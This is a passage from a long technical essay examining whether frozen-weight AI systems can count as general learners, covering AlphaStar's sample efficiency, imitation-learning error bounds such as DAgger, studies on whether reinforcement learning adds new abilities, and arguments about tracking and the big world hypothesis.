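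Mowshowitz concedes that memory features and light retraining don't "enable radical changes". Nathan Lambert goes further in his newsletter Interconnects, arguing that developers only need to keep scaling up whole systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The dispute over step 3 is therefore empirical. If Lambert is right, agents with frozen weights should keep getting better at a job over weeks, as new employees do, but if Patel is right, they should level off early no matter how good their notes are.

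Some systems already mix the two approaches. Javed mentions Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, whose weights the company regularly updates on data from many users at once. He counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. His complaint is partly about how much data an update takes, which would remain a problem even if every model's weights could change.

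### Bouchard's objection that AI learns too slowly

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 November 2025, focuses on how slowly AI systems learn. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that they could learn continually from new data, and argues that they would still fail because they would need far too much of it. Yarrow Bouchard explained this assumption in the comments after an automatic summary described the essay as an objection to static datasets. The essay's first title, "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", also suggests an objection to fixed weights.

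That replaces step 1 with the requirement that a general intelligence learn quickly from little experience. Freezing then matters much less, because a network that updated its weights every second could fail this requirement, and a frozen network could meet it by mastering new tasks from a few examples in its context window. A critic who holds Bouchard's view has no particular reason to welcome Oak Lab's systems unless they also learn faster.

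Bouchard gives several reasons why scale can't compensate for slow learning. The first is the electricity required. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation assumes that the method stays the same, so a more efficient one would need less. The second reason is that the data for many skills don't exist. Therapists, for example, almost never record their sessions, for privacy reasons, so a learner that needs thousands of examples can't get them. Bouchard also argues that tasks keep changing, and that models can't learn from video as they do from text. The essay bases its very low odds of AGI by 2032 on these points and on the claim, now out of date, that language models had never produced a correct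 new idea.

### How much practice AlphaStar needed

Bouchard's main evidence is AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. According to the essay, AlphaStar took 60,000 years of play against versions of itself to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. Bouchard compares this with a deliberate overestimate of human practice, in which a player turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth. That player has practiced for about 23 years (35 × 16/24), so by this estimate people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster (60,000 / 23 ≈ 2,600).

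The sum depends on whether the 60,000 years are one agent's experience or the total for many. DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of agents. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), main agents developed the final strategy, while other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in their opponents. Training reset one kind of exploiter each time it added a copy of that exploiter to the pool of opponents. A total for the league would therefore include a lot of practice that no single agent had, some of it by exploiters whose learning the resets erased.

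*AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent in the January 2019 version of AlphaStar had up to 200 years of play over 14 days. Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, said in an online question-and-answer session that 200 years was the maximum for any agent and came to about 10 million games. At that pace, one agent would need eleven and a half years to accumulate 60,000 years of play. The Grandmaster version came out nine months later, and DeepMind (2019) says that its league started afresh from agents trained on human games. A single agent would therefore have had to play at least 15 times as fast as its predecessors to reach 60,000 years, so the figure is more likely a total for the league.

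The choice and the estimate of human practice both make a large difference. The table also includes a more realistic professional, who has played eight hours a day for ten years.

| AlphaStar's self-play | All waking hours to age 35 (23 years) | Eight hours a day for ten years (3.3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 years, probably the whole league | About 2,600 times as much | About 18,000 times as much |
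| 200 years, the most for one agent in January 2019 | About 9 times as much | About 60 times as much |

The lower row is somewhat too favorable to AlphaStar. The January version beat professionals, but under looser limits than the Grandmaster version, which had to view the map through a camera, as people do, and act less often. The upper row is too unfavorable to it, because it compares a whole league with one person, and human professionals also depend on their opponents' practice. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which describes a later benchmark for learning from recorded games, reports about 20 million publicly available games averaging 11 minutes each. That is roughly 420 years of play, and people have played many more games than these.

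Both rows leave out AlphaStar's earlier imitation of human games. DeepMind (2019) reports that this stage alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" AI in 95% of games. Counting it would make AlphaStar look even slower to learn. People need less practice in every version of the calculation, but the factor could have anywhere from one digit to five.

Bouchard adds that AlphaStar couldn't adapt to its opponents. Some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the few Grandmasters kept meeting it and learned to beat it. Bouchard expects that five games in one sitting would favour AlphaStar, while a hundred games over a month would favour the human. This is a fair point against AlphaStar, but a 2026 agent could at least keep a file on each opponent.

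### What a learner brings to the task

Defenders of current AI often reply that people don't start from nothing either. Bouchard's figure of 23 years already answers part of this, because it counts sixteen hours a day from birth, which is a person's entire waking life. It therefore includes everything a player learned in childhood about seeing, moving and playing games, but not what people inherit through evolution.

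Evolution mostly provides senses, drives and a very good way of learning, while pretraining provides an enormous amount of knowledge and, with it, some ability to learn from context. What evolution passes on must fit in a genome of about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't include much knowledge of any particular subject. In his reflections on the Sutton interview, Patel describes the two processes as running in opposite directions, because evolution produced agents that pursue goals and can also imitate, while laboratories first built imitators and then trained them to pursue goals.

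Patel estimates that pretraining is equivalent to tens of thousands of years of human experience, so a model looks very slow to learn if all of that counts as practice. But developers only do it once. Sutton points out in the interview with Patel that each child has to learn about the world again, whereas a digital system could learn once and then be copied. Slow learning is therefore acceptable for skills that millions of users need. It is a much bigger problem for knowledge that only one company needs and that appears in only a few documents or conversations.

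Part of the slowness comes from how little information reinforcement learning uses. If a model attempts a long task and learns only whether it succeeded, it gets at most one bit of information from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a person also learns from everything they see along the way. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits per attempt. By the same reasoning, if winning or losing had been the only signal, AlphaStar's most experienced January agent would have got at most 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte, from its 200 years of play.

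Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "very fundamental". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that people learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning, in which they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. In his view, AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but these are differences of degree and are shrinking.

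If Greenblatt is right, the answer depends on how quickly data efficiency improves, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Estimates of how fast AI algorithms are improving usually measure compute efficiency instead, which is how little computation the learner needs, so they can't show how quickly Bouchard's gap is closing. A company that finds a way to process the same 10 trillion tokens with less computation improves only compute efficiency. A company that trains repeatedly on a small dataset may get more from each example, but it uses more computation to do so.

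Bouchard accepts that data efficiency has improved over the past decade, but gives no rate. If it doubled every two years, a gap of 2,600 times would take about 23 years to close, and a gap of 9 times about six. The uncertainty over what the 60,000 years refer to is therefore enough to move the closing date from the 2040s to the early 2030s.

These sums also depend on AlphaStar being typical of AI in general. AlphaStar learned by changing its weights over millions of games, whereas current models can also pick up a new task within their context window. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games show that a frozen network doesn't always need thousands of times as much practice as a person, though those games are short and becoming a StarCraft professional takes years.

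## What can be learned from a fixed dataset

Critics of frozen networks also object to the source of the training data, and this objection would apply even if the weights kept changing. Training on records of what other people did doesn't show where the network's own actions would have led. Theorists have described how this can cause small errors to compound and lead the network to wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

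### How small errors build up

Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, a method called imitation learning. The recordings almost always show the car in the middle of its lane. When the car drifts a little towards the verge, the network receives a view that the recordings hardly cover. That makes another mistake more likely, and the next one takes the car further off course.

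Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and ε the probability that the network picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the network's T chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the up to T steps that this mistake can spoil. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the extra error does grow this fast for some tasks. It quotes a formula that fits, for example, a program that counts items by calling out "odd" or "even", switching from its previous call each time. A single slip makes every later call wrong until a second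 slip cancels it. With a 1% chance of a slip per item, the formula gives about 0.5 wrong calls over 10 items but about 29 over 100.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the data that the recordings lack:

1. Train the network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the network act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
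4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again on all of it, and return to step 2.

The bound then becomes J(expert) + uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations the network's own actions lead to, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table gives both bounds for a 1% error rate, with u set to 1 and DAgger's constant left out.

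| Upper bound on the extra cost | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (T²ε) | 1 | 100 |
| Training on the network's own situations (uTε) | 0.1 | 1 |

These are worst cases, and a particular network may do much better. A bound of 100 over 100 steps means only that the theory doesn't rule out failure at every step. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because a 1% error rate may be harder to reach in the messy situations a network creates than in the tidy ones an expert creates.

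DAgger helps more when mistakes are recoverable. A driver can steer back to the middle of the lane, so u is small. But if the counting program can see only its last call, even a perfect expert who took over after a mistake would continue with the wrong calls. u can then be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

Pretraining a language model is also imitation learning. The model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. People's writing contains plenty of corrections and second thoughts, though, so the data include some examples of recovering from mistakes. A model that can go back and fix a line of a proof is closer to the driver than to the counting program.

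### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Compounding errors shrink as the network gets better at predicting the expert, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that remains however much data the network has.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings every opened box holds a prize. A model that learns from the recordings, without hearing what the expert was told, makes good predictions: the expert will open box 1 half the time, and will always win. The trouble starts when the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random and is then certain of the prize, because it treats its own choice as if it came from someone who knew. In symbols,

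P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

where "do" marks an action that the model took itself, without the expert's knowledge.

In a longer example, the model had to find the best of five slot machines, which paid out 75% of the time while the others paid out 25%. The expert in the data played the best machine in 60% of rounds. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence of what the expert knew, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three 20-round runs it settled on a worse machine. When it used only the payouts as evidence, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

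A doctor normally writes a diagnosis after an examination, so the diagnosis is evidence about the patient. A diagnosis written by a language model is not evidence, but the model may go on to supply findings that support it, because diagnoses in its training data come with such findings.

Ortega and colleagues show that training can remove the bias if an expert responds to each of the model's actions by saying what they would have done. They knew of no general way to remove it using recordings alone. Once the model acts differently from the expert in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer shows what would have happened next. They also say the problem is negligible when the model can see nearly everything the expert was reacting to. A driver's view of the road comes close to that, but a negotiator's emails may leave out the instructions the negotiator was following.

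### Learning from recordings how to experiment

A fixed dataset can still teach a network how to find things out for itself. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to run experiments just by reading about other people's, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

One experiment used a task with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The links and their strengths changed in every episode. The player first had five steps to experiment, enough to change each variable once and watch the effects, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. A network learned the task only by imitating recordings of an optimal player. In all the recordings, changing D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D either was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E.

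The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were also optimal more often than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the target variable its highest value. So it had learned to interpret the results of its experiments, including a result that never occurred in its data. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, it also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen tested.

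This is consistent with the example of the prize and the frog. The optimal player in these recordings starts each episode with no more information than the network has, and the recordings show everything it learns after that. Imitating its actions doesn't mislead the network, because they depend only on information the network also has.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of a player experimenting to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered. Chinchilla could then solve cases where the answer was a property that had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The internet contains many explained experiments, from scientific papers to accounts of how someone tracked down a bug, so pretraining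 data include many interventions that the model did not make itself.

The causal systems in these experiments were small and had no feedback loops, and the recordings came from a player who experimented flawlessly. Lampinen and colleagues expect that active training would generally produce more robust strategies. The network also had to be free to act during the test, because it could not discover the new links by watching alone. A model trained offline can therefore learn how to experiment, but it still has to interact with the world to use what it learned.

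### The call for an "era of experience"

Current language models now learn from their own attempts as well as from recorded data. During reinforcement learning, they practise in situations that their own mistakes created, and their scores depend on what their actions achieved. This fixes much of what goes wrong in pure imitation, at least for tasks whose results a program can check.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) called for a much larger shift in this direction. They credit human data with making language models very general, but predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". According to Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, their argument builds on AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems.

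The prediction assumes that practice can take a model well beyond the human data it started from. It did in Go, as AlphaGo showed. Researchers disagree about whether practice gives language models new abilities or just makes them more reliable at things they could already sometimes do.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, even though it can no longer solve the second problem. With 128 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only one.

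Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

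They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, widened the range of problems the model could solve, while practice did not. This poses a problem for critics of offline training, because distillation is imitation from a fixed dataset.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached a more optimistic conclusion. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as finding that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could do on two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model handled badly. Four of the *ProRL* researchers then worked on a more sceptical paper, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which reports that across its benchmarks, more questions lost a correct solution after training than gained one.

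The update rule is part of the explanation. It multiplies each adjustment by R − b, the attempt's score minus the average score. If every attempt at a problem fails, the score and the average are both zero, so the weights don't change. Standard reinforcement learning therefore can't learn from a problem the model never solves.

Sun and colleagues found a way around this. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no solutions could have been in the pretraining data. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training it with pass-or-fail scoring alone did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which raised the success rate slightly above zero, and switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. For about 450 more steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then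 its success rate rose sharply, until it solved all of them. In a separate set of tasks about bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did badly when a problem required a qualitatively different solution.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) explain much of the disagreement by training models from scratch, so that they knew exactly what was in the data. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. The models' skills also carried over to a new type of story problem after reinforcement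 learning, but only if about 1% of the pretraining data had been of that type, and 0.1% was not enough.

It is still unclear how much a model must learn before reinforcement learning can teach it a new skill. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that reinforcement learning could combine two skills into a new one as long as the model had mastered each separately. But in the experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), the model also needed earlier training on some examples of the skills in combination.

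Results from 2026 are still mixed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. This suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed. However, with 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the trained model's token choices helped more than its own score suggests.

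Practice seems to help more on tasks that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions that take two searches, where the second search depends on what the first one finds. Out of 100 test questions, the model gained five that it previously couldn't answer in 64 attempts, and lost one. When the same model instead imitated example solutions to the same training problems, it gained three and lost seven. A critic of offline data would predict this result, but the numbers are small, and the researchers assembled the solutions from annotations rather than recording a skilled searcher. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't catch up, because in other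 studies the base model did so only after dozens or hundreds.

The table compares several of these results and one from *What Broke & Why* (2026), which flatly concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's abilities.

| Source and task | Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, competition mathematics | 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
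| Same | 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| *What Broke & Why*, model with 14 billion weights | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-step search | 64 | 77% | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues, invented puzzle language | 128 | 0% | 100% |

The puzzle result shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities. The other results suggest that it often doesn't, especially in subjects that pretraining already covers well. Most of these experiments used small open models and short training runs, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Its developers have far more computing power and can keep giving the model harder problems as it improves.

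Pass@k is also a questionable measure of whether an ability is new. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model would produce every solution that the trained model does. A program that plays random legal moves in Go would likewise eventually play one of AlphaZero's best games, but nobody concludes from this that AlphaZero's training added nothing. If training turns a one-in-a-million success into a reliable one, the model has gained an ability for all practical purposes.

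### What remains when practice ends before release

None of these remedies requires a network to keep learning after release. DAgger ends by choosing one fixed network, and its guarantee applies to that network. So the objection to recorded data is no reason to reject a model that acted extensively during training and was then frozen.

The guarantee assumes that the network will meet the same kinds of situation in use as it did in training. Developers can build a practice version of a web browser or a spreadsheet, but not of every company's accounting system. In an unfamiliar system the error rate may be much higher than in training, and the errors can compound again. The model may be able to work out what to do by experimenting, as the networks of Lampinen and colleagues did, if the experiments are quick and do little harm and it can see the results. A new employee can learn to use a search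 filter this way, but not how to dismiss a supplier.

Practice also requires a way to score attempts. Programs can check proofs and code, but they can't readily check whether a therapist's remark helped a patient, which may only become clear months later. For work like this, models still depend mainly on recordings and graders' opinions.

If practice works best on problems just beyond a model's current reach, as the experiments with arithmetic and puzzles suggest, then learning something hard takes many stages, each making the next possible. Developers can arrange those stages during training for skills that many customers want. But a skill that only one workplace needs would have to be learned after release, when a frozen model can build on its progress only through its context and notes.

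## Why a fixed solution falls behind in a changing or very large world

A network could train on ideal data until the day of its release and still go out of date. Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued for about two decades that in many situations the best learner never stops adapting. This is an objection to freezing itself, so it applies however good the training data were. It counts against any system that never changes how it responds, but a system with frozen weights can still change its responses.

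### A quantity that drifts

Suppose a system has to keep estimating a quantity that drifts, such as a supplier's typical delivery time. At each step the true value changes by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The system has only noisy measurements of it, y, whose errors have variance 1.

An estimate that was exactly right when it was frozen gets steadily worse. The random moves are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error after T steps is 0.01T. After 100 steps the estimate is no better than a single noisy measurement, and after 1,000 steps its expected squared error is 10.

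Now let the system keep one number, m, and adjust it after every measurement:

m ← m + 0.1(y − m)

Each adjustment keeps 90% of the old error, including the latest drift, and lets in 10% of the measurement's noise. Once the expected squared error has settled at some level P, it satisfies P = (0.9)²(P + 0.01) + (0.1)²(1), which gives

P = [(0.9)²(0.01) + (0.1)²(1)] / [0.1 × 1.9] ≈ 0.095

The frozen estimate's error passes this level at the tenth step and keeps growing. The table compares other ways of updating m.

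| How the system updates m | Expected squared error after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Never, after starting exactly right | 10 |
| Averages all measurements so far, with equal weight | 3.3 |
| Moves 1% of the way to each new measurement | 0.50 |
| Moves 10% of the way | 0.095 |
| Moves 50% of the way | 0.34 |
| Copies the latest measurement | 1 |

The plain average uses every measurement but still does badly, because it gives a measurement from a thousand steps ago as much weight as the latest one. So a system that remembers everything can also fall behind if it doesn't give outdated information less weight.

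The best rule is fixed, and only m changes. Like the coin-guessing player that kept notes, a network with frozen weights could apply such a rule if it kept m in its carried state. The example is therefore a good argument against a system that keeps nothing from one step to the next, but not against one with fixed weights and a memory.

### Adapting when nothing changes

It is less obvious that a learner should keep adapting in a world whose rules stay the same, but Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that it often should. They use "tracking" to mean continually adjusting a solution to current circumstances instead of converging on a single best one. Koop's master's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), describes the experiments in detail.

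The simplest takes place in a world of 20 positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. At each step the agent either wanders to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour where it is. Its task is to predict the probability of seeing black if it looks. It can store only one number, w, which it converts to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). After each look it updates the number by

w ← w + α(c − p)

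where c is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size. The loss is the same as in training a language model, with colours in place of tokens.

The best fixed prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. An agent that kept adjusting w, with a well-chosen α, had a loss of 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half of them and 0.45 when it looked on 20%. These losses correspond to giving the right colour a probability of about 90%, 79% and 64%. The colours never changed, but the agent tended to stay in one region for a while, so what it had just seen helped it predict what it would see next. With very large step sizes, the agent became overconfident and did worse than the fixed prediction. When it rarely looked, it did better if it gradually forgot what it had learned, with w fading towards zero between looks.

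Koop attributes the advantage of tracking to the agent's limited memory. An agent with enough memory for a complete model of the 20 positions could solve the task.

The second experiment used Go on a five-by-five board. Two programs judged positions by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. One trained on 250,000 games against itself, then kept its weights fixed. The other, the tracking program, started each game with small random weights and trained on 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. In matches of 200 games, the tracking program won 62.5% when the patterns covered single points, 80.5% when they went up to two by two, and 86.5% when they went up to three by three. In the last match, it used about 9 minutes of computing time per game, while its opponent's training took 22 minutes.

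In an example from Koop, the fixed program lost by playing in the centre, because a stone there is usually valuable. In that position, only a corner move would have saved its stones. The tracking program could learn that the corner mattered in this game.

Koop found it slightly surprising that more detailed patterns increased the tracking program's lead, since the added detail should have made a fixed solution more adequate. Koop suggests that both programs got closer to perfect play, where a small advantage from tuning to the current position is enough to win.

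These results may support critics of frozen networks less than they want. The winning program adapted well, but it erased everything it had learned after each game, so it didn't accumulate experience, which is what critics usually complain frozen models can't do. It also learned from simulated games, and an agent can't simulate a client in the same way.

Silver then combined both kinds of memory in one program, which learned long-term weights in 100,000 games beforehand and short-term weights during each game. Against the open-source program GnuGo at its weakest level, Silver's program won 5% of games with the long-term weights alone, 18% with the short-term weights alone, and 32% with both. *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* develops the combination into a general architecture called Dyna-2.

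A 2026 agent with notes and files similarly combines fixed and changing parts, but its memory is mostly text. The short-term memory in Silver's program was also a set of weights, which the program trained by a gradient rule. Silver's result supports the combination, but it can't show that text is good enough for the changing part.

### A formal definition of never ceasing to learn

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out to define the kind of problem in which "the best agents never stop learning". As in Legg and Hutter's work, an agent is a function from a history h to the probabilities of its next action. The definition has several parts:

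- A basis, B, is a set of agents to search through, such as all possible settings of a particular network's weights.
- A learning rule, σ, picks a member of B after each history. The resulting agent, λ, behaves as λ(h) = σ(h)(h).
- An agent reaches the basis if it can settle down. That means there is some history h, and some member b of B, such that λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every continuation h′ that can follow.
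- A continual learning agent is one that searches through B and never reaches it.
- A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all of its best agents are continual learning agents.

As an example, Abel and colleagues compared two learners over 250 runs in a set of ten mazes with different walls and rewards. At each step, there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the current maze would be replaced by another, and the learner could see its position but not which maze it was in. One learner kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero and so settled on a fixed policy. The learner that kept adapting earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

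Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis, B. For example, one rule moves its guess m 10% of the way to each measurement y. If B contains all constant guesses, the rule switches among them forever and is a continual learner. If B instead contains all rules of the form m ← m + a(y − m), each with its own constant a, the same rule is a single member of B, so it never searches and is not a continual learner. Abel and colleagues prove that, with a minor exception, any continual problem stops being one under some other basis.

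They deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need a reference point, and in practice designers have an obvious one in the networks they can build and the weights those networks can have. By that standard, a frozen network has stopped learning. But if each setting of the weights comes with a memory, the members of B can adapt without changing their weights. The best agents must then keep changing their weights only if no frozen setting can do equally well, even with the best use of its memory.

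A fixed program with memory could probably keep up with the changing mazes. The fixed policies in the experiment chose each move from the current position alone. A program that had learned all ten mazes in advance could store the probability of being in each one, update those ten numbers whenever it hit a wall or found a reward, and move accordingly. It would adapt after every switch without changing its rules. It would fail if the next maze were new to it and its memory had no room for another map.

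*Position* (2026) applies the definition to released systems and argues that they should keep learning. In its view, the usual practice of training a system and then freezing it treats deployment as a series of non-continual problems. Replacing a frozen model with a newer one is a slow form of tracking. In the drift example, developers who supplied a new, exact estimate every 1,000 steps would have an average squared error of about 5. To match the simple rule, they would need to supply one about every 20 steps. Regular releases can therefore keep up with slow changes that affect everyone, such as new versions of a programming language, but they are much less useful for a client whose preferences change every week.

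### Whether the memory is flexible and large enough

A fixed rule for updating a memory can be wrong for the circumstances. Suppose the drifting quantity speeds up to a variance of 1 per step. The rule that moves m 10% of the way then settles at a squared error of about 4.3, while moving 60% of the way would give about 0.62. A more flexible system would adjust the percentage too. Koop tested such a method, which Sutton published in 1992, and it improved on a constant step size even in the world of black and white positions.

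The percentage then becomes another number in the carried state, and a fixed rule governs how it changes. Similarly, a network that trains continually changes by a fixed rule, gradient descent. Every learner has some part that stays the same, so the important difference is how much of the rest can change. Updating its notes may not let a language model change everything that new circumstances require.

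The argument about size comes from the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper. The hypothesis, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) had already made agents in a "vastly more complex world" the goal of its research programme. According to Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, Javed argued in a talk that an agent so much smaller than its environment could not represent the best policy "even in the limit of infinite data". Collecting more data before release would therefore not solve the problem, because the agent lacks the capacity to hold everything the data could teach it.

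Sutton explained to Sequoia Capital why a very large world calls for continual learning. A small agent can only approximate the world, and its approximation will be poor if it has to cover everything. The approximation will be much better if the agent tunes it to the part of the world it is in, but the agent then has to retune it when it moves on. For example, suppose a company has 100,000 clients, about 500 of whom matter in any month, and its sales system has room for the details of 1,000. A fixed selection covers 1% of the clients, while one that changes with the work can cover nearly all of those who matter.

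Sutton and Javed argue that a bigger network would not solve the problem, because the world contains other agents. Javed adds that two of the largest systems in existence could not fully model each other, because each is as complex as the other. As computing power grows, so does the complexity of a world full of computers. This argument is convincing for markets, negotiations and computer security, where opponents also improve, but less so for a company's payroll, which doesn't get harder when a competitor gets more computing power.

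*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a paper in economic theory, treats the size of a world as relative to the decision maker's ability. In its model, a learner with limited memory comes close to ideal statistical reasoning in a very small world and moves further from it as the world gets bigger. So the same job could be a big world for one system and a small one for a later system with better memory.

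*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" that larger models trained on more tasks converge on the same underlying representation of reality. If that is right, sufficiently broad training could prepare an agent for the real world with no further learning. This is a reason to doubt that general skills need constant revision, but the agent would still need current facts. Even a perfect understanding of how businesses work would not include the fact that a particular supplier started delivering late last Tuesday.

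Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!* Their agent is a small part of the world it acts in, like a pattern on an endless grid of cells, so its capacity is finite and there are behaviours it can't produce. They prove that such an agent does worse if it stops learning, provided its goal is to maximise "interactivity", which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. In the version they train, the score is how much continued learning reduces prediction error, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by construction. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping accounts, must continue to learn.

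Their description of an agent also doesn't specify what has to change. The agent has an internal state that a fixed function updates after each observation. They suggest thinking of that state as a network's weights, but another kind of memory would fit the same equations. In their experiment, changing the weights was not enough by itself. A deep network of a common nonlinear type kept training but failed to sustain interactivity, while purely linear networks succeeded and did better as they grew.

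The big world argument thus applies to any finite learner, and for a frozen network the question is how much the carried state can hold. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, each token holds at most 17 bits, so a context window of a million tokens holds at most about 2 megabytes. A network with a trillion weights, the size Sutton and Javed are aiming for, takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, about half a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of what the weights store is knowledge that a new employee would also bring to the job.

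A context window is better compared with the amount of new information a job adds. Someone who read for eight hours every working day at 250 words a minute would get through about 30 million words in a year, or roughly 40 million tokens. An agent could easily store all of it in files, and much of it would never matter again. But an agent with a context window of a million tokens can work with only a fortieth of it at a time, so it has to find the right passages when it needs them and recognise which ones are out of date.

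## The claim that every learning system uses the same optimisation

Defenders of today's models also argue that every learning system, including the brain, improves through small corrections that reduce some kind of error, so a trained network should count as a learner too. The mildest version of this claim is only about the update rule. Bolder versions compare training with evolution, or count the laboratory and its users as part of the learner.

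### Pretraining as online learning that someone stopped

In the update rule w ← w − η∇L, the gradient depends on the current weights and the current batch of examples, not on where the examples came from. A network trained on a single pass through shuffled text would end up with the same weights if that text had arrived live in the same order. On this view, developers already have a system that learns from a stream of data, and they stop its learning at release.

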